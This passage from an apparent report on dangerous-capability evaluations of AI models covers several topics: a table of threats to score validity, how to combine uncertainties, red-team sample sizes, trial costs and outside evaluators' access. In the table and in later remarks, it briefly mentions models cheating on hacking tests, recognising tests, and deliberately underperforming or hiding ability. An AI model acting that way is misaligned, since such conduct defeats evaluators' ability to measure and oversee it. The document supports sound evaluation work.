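| Small token budget | McFadyen and colleagues; general benchmarks | Too low | 0.3 to 11.9 | Good, but models vary widely | Indirect |
| Weak scaffold | Dhakal and colleagues; web hacking | Too low | 14 to 17 | Fair: spending also differed | Direct |
| Weak scaffold | Shi and colleagues; reaching chosen code in programs | Too low | About 30 for two models | Fair: one attempt per task | Direct |
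| Weak scaffold | Starace; office and research tasks | Too low | 6 to 28 | Weak: tools also differed | Indirect |
| Prompt wording | Messing; general knowledge | Either | 1.4 across four wordings | Fair: one benchmark | Indirect |
| Answer options | Gringras; general knowledge | Too high | 9.2, or 4.3 after correcting for guessing | Fair: the scorer also changed | Close to written biology tests |
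| Refusals | OpenAI; biology | Too low | Up to 27 on one test | Good as an upper limit | Direct |
| Cheating | Kouremetis and colleagues; hacking | Too high | 7 (3–11) | Fair: warnings may also deter honest research | Direct |
| Test recognition | Vishwarupe and colleagues; software | Either | Unknown, probably under 26 | None on the size of the effect | Unknown |
| Leaked answers | No published estimate | Too high | Unknown | None | Direct |
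| Lenient automated scoring | METR; software | Too high | 24 (about 16–29) | Fair: small human baseline | Indirect |
| Faulty tasks | Kirgis and colleagues; customer service | Too low | Up to 19 | Fair: some excluded tasks may just be hard | Indirect |
| Older model | Gringras and Salahshoor; published research | Too low | 3 to 9 months of progress | Fair: most test dates are estimates | Small for developers testing new models |

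Ranking the rows by size would be a mistake because some figures are averages and others are gaps between the best and worst settings, which noise exaggerates. The factor of 2.5 for laboratory work is also on a different scale from the rest.

The direction column is more useful for a first pass. A developer whose model scores below the threshold can start with the rows marked "too low", because correcting the others would usually move the score further from the threshold. On OpenAI's questions about tacit laboratory knowledge, Astra was 17 points below the threshold with refusals counted as failures. If Astra would have done as well on the questions it refused as on the rest, removing refusals would add about 23 points. Assuming an uncertainty of 6 points, which is a guess, the chance of crossing the threshold would be about 85%. Refusals would therefore rank near the top for that test. If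 the test had answer options, the amount they raised the score would hardly matter.

The direction of a threat's effect also helps to decide when to follow general advice. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that cyber evaluations include active defenders. This is most valuable for a model that already beats an undefended network, because if a model fails without defenders, adding them will rarely change the conclusion. But realistic conditions can also make an attack easier. RAND observed one AI model save time and money by building on an earlier model's break-in, so a test that always starts from a clean system may understate the risk to a system that its owners haven't fully repaired.

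### Threats that act together

Treating threats one at a time can give the wrong answer even if each estimate is right. In the worked example, the four expected shifts add up to +10, and the combined uncertainty is √(8² + 10² + 5² + 15²), or about 20 points. At a score of 48%, the chance that the fully corrected score is over the threshold is 46%, compared with 84% after correcting only for the token budget. At 72%, the chance that it is under the threshold is 14%, compared with 70% after correcting only for the missing construct, so a developer who made only that correction would probably reach the wrong decision.

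The sum is only approximate. Adding the shifts for budget and scaffold to 72% gives 102%, which is impossible, so the real calculation is better done in log-odds.

The size of one shift can also depend on another. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that the larger token budget added 15.5 points when models were told whether each answer was right, but 8.3 points when they weren't. AISI acknowledges that both its token cap and its simple scaffold lower its hacking scores. A better scaffold might make extra tokens more useful, or it might help the model solve the same tasks that extra tokens would. In the second case, adding the two separately measured gains would count some improvement twice.

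This objection is strong against using the one-at-a-time ranking to make a final decision, but weaker against using it to choose experiments. Testing every combination of a dozen threats would take thousands of settings, so evaluators need some way to choose the few threats worth testing together.

### Threats that nobody has measured

A designer who leaves an unmeasured threat out of the calculation assumes that it shifts the score by exactly zero, with no uncertainty, which is a much stronger claim than admitting ignorance. It is better to give the threat a *b* of zero and a large *s*. In the worked example, such a threat with an *s* of 15 would have a 21% chance of lifting the score of 48% over the threshold. It would rank third, above the answer format, whose effect the designer has measured and found to be small.

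Someone still has to choose *s*. Turner and colleagues asked experts, but forecasts of the Active Site trial were inaccurate, which is a reason to be suspicious of an *s* of 5 points based only on opinion.

Sometimes the size of an effect has a known limit even without an estimate, such as the 26-point limit on the effect of test recognition. Without such limits, *s* could be arbitrarily large, which would push the chance towards 50% and make every poorly understood threat look urgent.

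### Average effects and worst cases

When the threat model includes capable attackers, *b* should be the expected gain from the best scaffold they could plausibly find, not the average effect of changing scaffolds. The average is more appropriate for claims about ordinary users, as long as it is specific to the model under test.

The rule is harder to apply to thresholds that don't contain a number. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity refers to "many" hardened systems, so *m* is undefined until someone specifies how many systems and how often the model must succeed. An evaluator can still use a criterion such as "at least one reproducible success against each of three agreed targets". Stating the criterion would make explicit a judgement that the developer is already making, though people might then treat an arbitrary number as more meaningful than it is.

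When harms are rare, a test with no failures may provide little evidence of safety. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares a model that produces a harmful output once in 1,000 prompts with one that does so once in 2,000. If 520 prompts produce nothing harmful, the odds that the model is the riskier one fall only to 0.77 times their starting value. Cutting the odds to a tenth would take about 4,600 prompts with no harmful output. If both rates were ten times higher, 458 would be enough.

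Better elicitation can achieve far more than extra prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a method succeeds 90% of the time against dangerous models and 10% of the time against safe ones. A single failed attempt then cuts the odds that the model is dangerous to a ninth. This evidence comes from the difference between the two success rates, so a method that succeeded 90% of the time against both kinds of model would provide none. For rare harms, a designer should therefore usually improve elicitation before adding questions. The calculation assumes that attempts are roughly independent, which would be false if a model recognised the test and hid its ability throughout.

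### Effects that go out of date

An effect can even change sign from one generation of models to the next. On FrontierMath, McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting the token budget among ten attempts raised success slightly on average but lowered it for three of the four newest models. The test had only 12 problems, so chance may partly explain this result, but gains from splitting were smaller for newer models on all five benchmarks.

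A designer can allow for this by increasing *s* as an estimate ages. If each shift in the worked example has an additional independent uncertainty of 10 points, the chance that the token budget lifts the score of 48% falls from 84% to 73%, and the chance that the answer format does so rises from 1% to 14%. Age therefore matters most for threats a designer has dismissed, because a little extra uncertainty can make them worth checking again.

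A new version of the same model can also change the result, as AISI found with Claude Mythos Preview. An evaluator who tests an interim version should therefore at least repeat the tasks closest to the threshold on the released version.

### Whether validity can be a number

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that construct validity rests on theory and a network of evidence, so no single number can establish it. The idea comes from Cronbach and Meehl. A nomological network maps how an ability should relate to particular tasks and to other abilities. Researchers should draw up this map first, then design tests for the tasks, and finally check that the scores are related where the theory predicts it and unrelated where it doesn't.

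Freiesleben's example is reasoning, but the approach would also suit biology. If a written test measures the ability to help in a laboratory, then models with higher scores should give novices advice that works better, even when their questions are vague. When the evidence doesn't fit these predictions, either the test or the theory could be wrong, and Freiesleben would usually suspect the test first.

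The theory also matters for *b*. In the cloning part of the Active Site trial, AI helped less than written tests suggested, and either missing manual skill or bad advice could explain why. The correction might be −20 points today under either explanation, but it should shrink as models improve if the cause is bad advice, and it may last much longer if the cause is missing manual skill. A designer who knows only the size of the correction can't tell whether to expect it to shrink.

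Freiesleben is right that we can't tell what a test measures from a shift in points. But a developer has to decide about a release before anyone finishes the network, and refusing to estimate the missing construct's effect amounts to setting it at zero. Freiesleben accepts that when attention moves to the legal or ethical consequences of scores, researchers should also draw on Messick's tradition of judging whether the evidence justifies a particular use. This already applies to dangerous-capability evaluations, so they need both the theory and a provisional estimate of the effect.

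Checking a network may also be difficult. METR notes that many benchmark scores appear highly correlated across domains. Better models tend to do better at everything, so a biology score could predict good laboratory advice just because it reflects general ability. That correlation would then be poor evidence that the test measures anything specific to biology.

### From the ranking to a plan

Before running any experiment, the developer should decide what each result could change. *From More to Better* (2026), which concerns AI products in general, recommends giving every evaluation a clear role in a decision. Some evaluations help developers find and fix weaknesses. Others are guardrails that can block a launch even when average quality has improved, and only these need the full ranking of threats.

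Producing findings faster than anyone can use them has little point. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a deployment in which evaluators reported findings every fortnight, but engineers changed the live system only three times in five months. The firm may have bundled its fixes into a few releases, but even so, weekly testing would probably have improved its decisions very little.

The first experiment can be a cheap screen. Suppose an evaluator has 40 hacking tasks and wants to test two scaffolds, two prompt wordings, and the model with and without its safeguards. Trying every task once under each of the eight combinations takes 320 attempts, or about $3,200 at $10 per attempt. If the token cap is large, the evaluator can also use the logs to work out the scores at smaller caps.

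With the illustrative variances from Miller's formula, each factor's estimated effect would have a standard error of about 7 points. That is small enough to distinguish a 20-point effect from zero, but not a 10-point effect from a 5-point one. The evaluator then enters the estimates as *b* and *s* and sets aside any threat whose plausible range of effects can't bring the score to the threshold. A non-significant effect can stay on the list if the score is close enough to the threshold.

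The next experiment should test the two highest-ranked threats in combination. If these are the scaffold and the token budget, the evaluator might run four scaffolds with a cap of 50 million tokens. Five attempts at each of 71 tasks with each scaffold would total 1,420 attempts and cost about $14,200. The results would show whether extra tokens help more with some scaffolds than with others.

To measure what the tasks leave out, the developer also needs an outside criterion, such as a laboratory trial or a network with defenders.

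### What trials cost and how often to run them

According to METR, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, the Virology Capabilities Test an estimated $0.4 million, and LAB-Bench $2.9 million. A trial can therefore cost less than a large benchmark, but this comparison favors trials because evaluators can rerun a benchmark on each new model for very little money. However, models beat many benchmarks within months, after which a high score no longer helps to rule out danger.

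Time and staff are bigger obstacles than money. The trial needed four people's full attention for more than a year, and developers launched four new frontier models while it was running. Companies typically have a few days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR therefore proposes running trials alongside the release cycle, perhaps twice a year, and using them to check the benchmarks that developers run on every model. Two trials a year would cost $3.8 million at the price of the first.

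Evaluators would calibrate a benchmark by running it on the same models that participants use in the trial. The difference between the benchmark and trial results, on a common scale, would give a first estimate of *b* for the missing construct. Developers could apply that estimate to new models until the next trial, increasing *s* as time passes. Researchers would need several trials to estimate how much laboratory success rises with each gain on the benchmark.

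Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so letting participants use another model adds little expense. But if everyone can use every model, the trial measures only their combined benefit. Estimating the benefit of each model separately would require more participants.

How precise a trial needs to be also depends on the threshold. In the Active Site trial, the share of people who completed the core tasks was 1.4 percentage points lower with AI, with a 95% interval from about −10 to +7 points. If a developer had set the threshold at a 15-point benefit, the trial would have been strong evidence that the mid-2025 models were below it for novices like these. If the threshold had been 5 points, the trial would not have settled whether the models were below it.

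Running trials twice a year is acceptable only if the developer can tighten safeguards after release. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so its developer needs good evidence before release. METR advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that they are necessary, because developing them can take months. Under the ranking rule, having safeguards ready reduces the harm done while the developer responds to a bad result.

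### The access evaluators need

Outside evaluators can correct a threat only if the developer gives them the means. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish access to the model, information about it, and time to test it. They define three overall levels:

- At the first level, evaluators can query the model and read its outputs, but receive minimal information about it.
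- At the second, they can see some of the model's internal workings and receive substantial information.
- At the third, they have full access to its internals, can train it further, and receive comprehensive information.

Charnock's team links these levels to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term precisely.

Evaluators can use the ranking to decide which kind of access to negotiate for. To measure refusals, they mainly need a version of the model without safeguards, which a developer can provide even at the first level. Seeing the model's written reasoning helps them tell refusal or deliberate underperformance from inability. Internal activity is more useful for detecting whether the model recognizes a test, and information about training data is more useful for finding leaked answers. If the main threats are the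 scaffold and the token budget, time and generous usage limits may help more than access to the model's internals.

Evaluators often have little time. Charnock and colleagues report that two outside groups had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the longest periods in their classification exceed 20 working days. A week may be enough for a small screen, but it leaves little time to find a broken tool, fix it and rerun the affected tasks. Wider access also has drawbacks for developers, including the staff time it takes and a greater risk of leaks. Temporary accounts and controlled interfaces can reduce that risk without giving evaluators a copy of the model.

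Outside checks are currently rare. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. When both developers and outsiders reported results, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings needed for reproduction and the developers supplied none. A reader trying to estimate *b* for a developer's token cap would often not know what the cap was.

Some evaluators want access throughout development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier, and calls for outside evaluators with the same access as employees. Apollo has an interest in the proposal because it is becoming such an evaluator, but its point about timing is sound, since even a perfect correction to the final score can't change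 a decision the developer made months before.

Companies have started to move in this direction. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the science of outside evaluation and the field's independence.

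More access won't by itself resolve the doubts about the science, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. An embedded evaluator may learn less that is relevant to a release decision from a month of rewording prompts than from a week of working on the scaffold. Before the work begins, the evaluator and the developer should agree on the threshold, the threats most likely to change the decision, and what the developer will do if the corrected score crosses the threshold.
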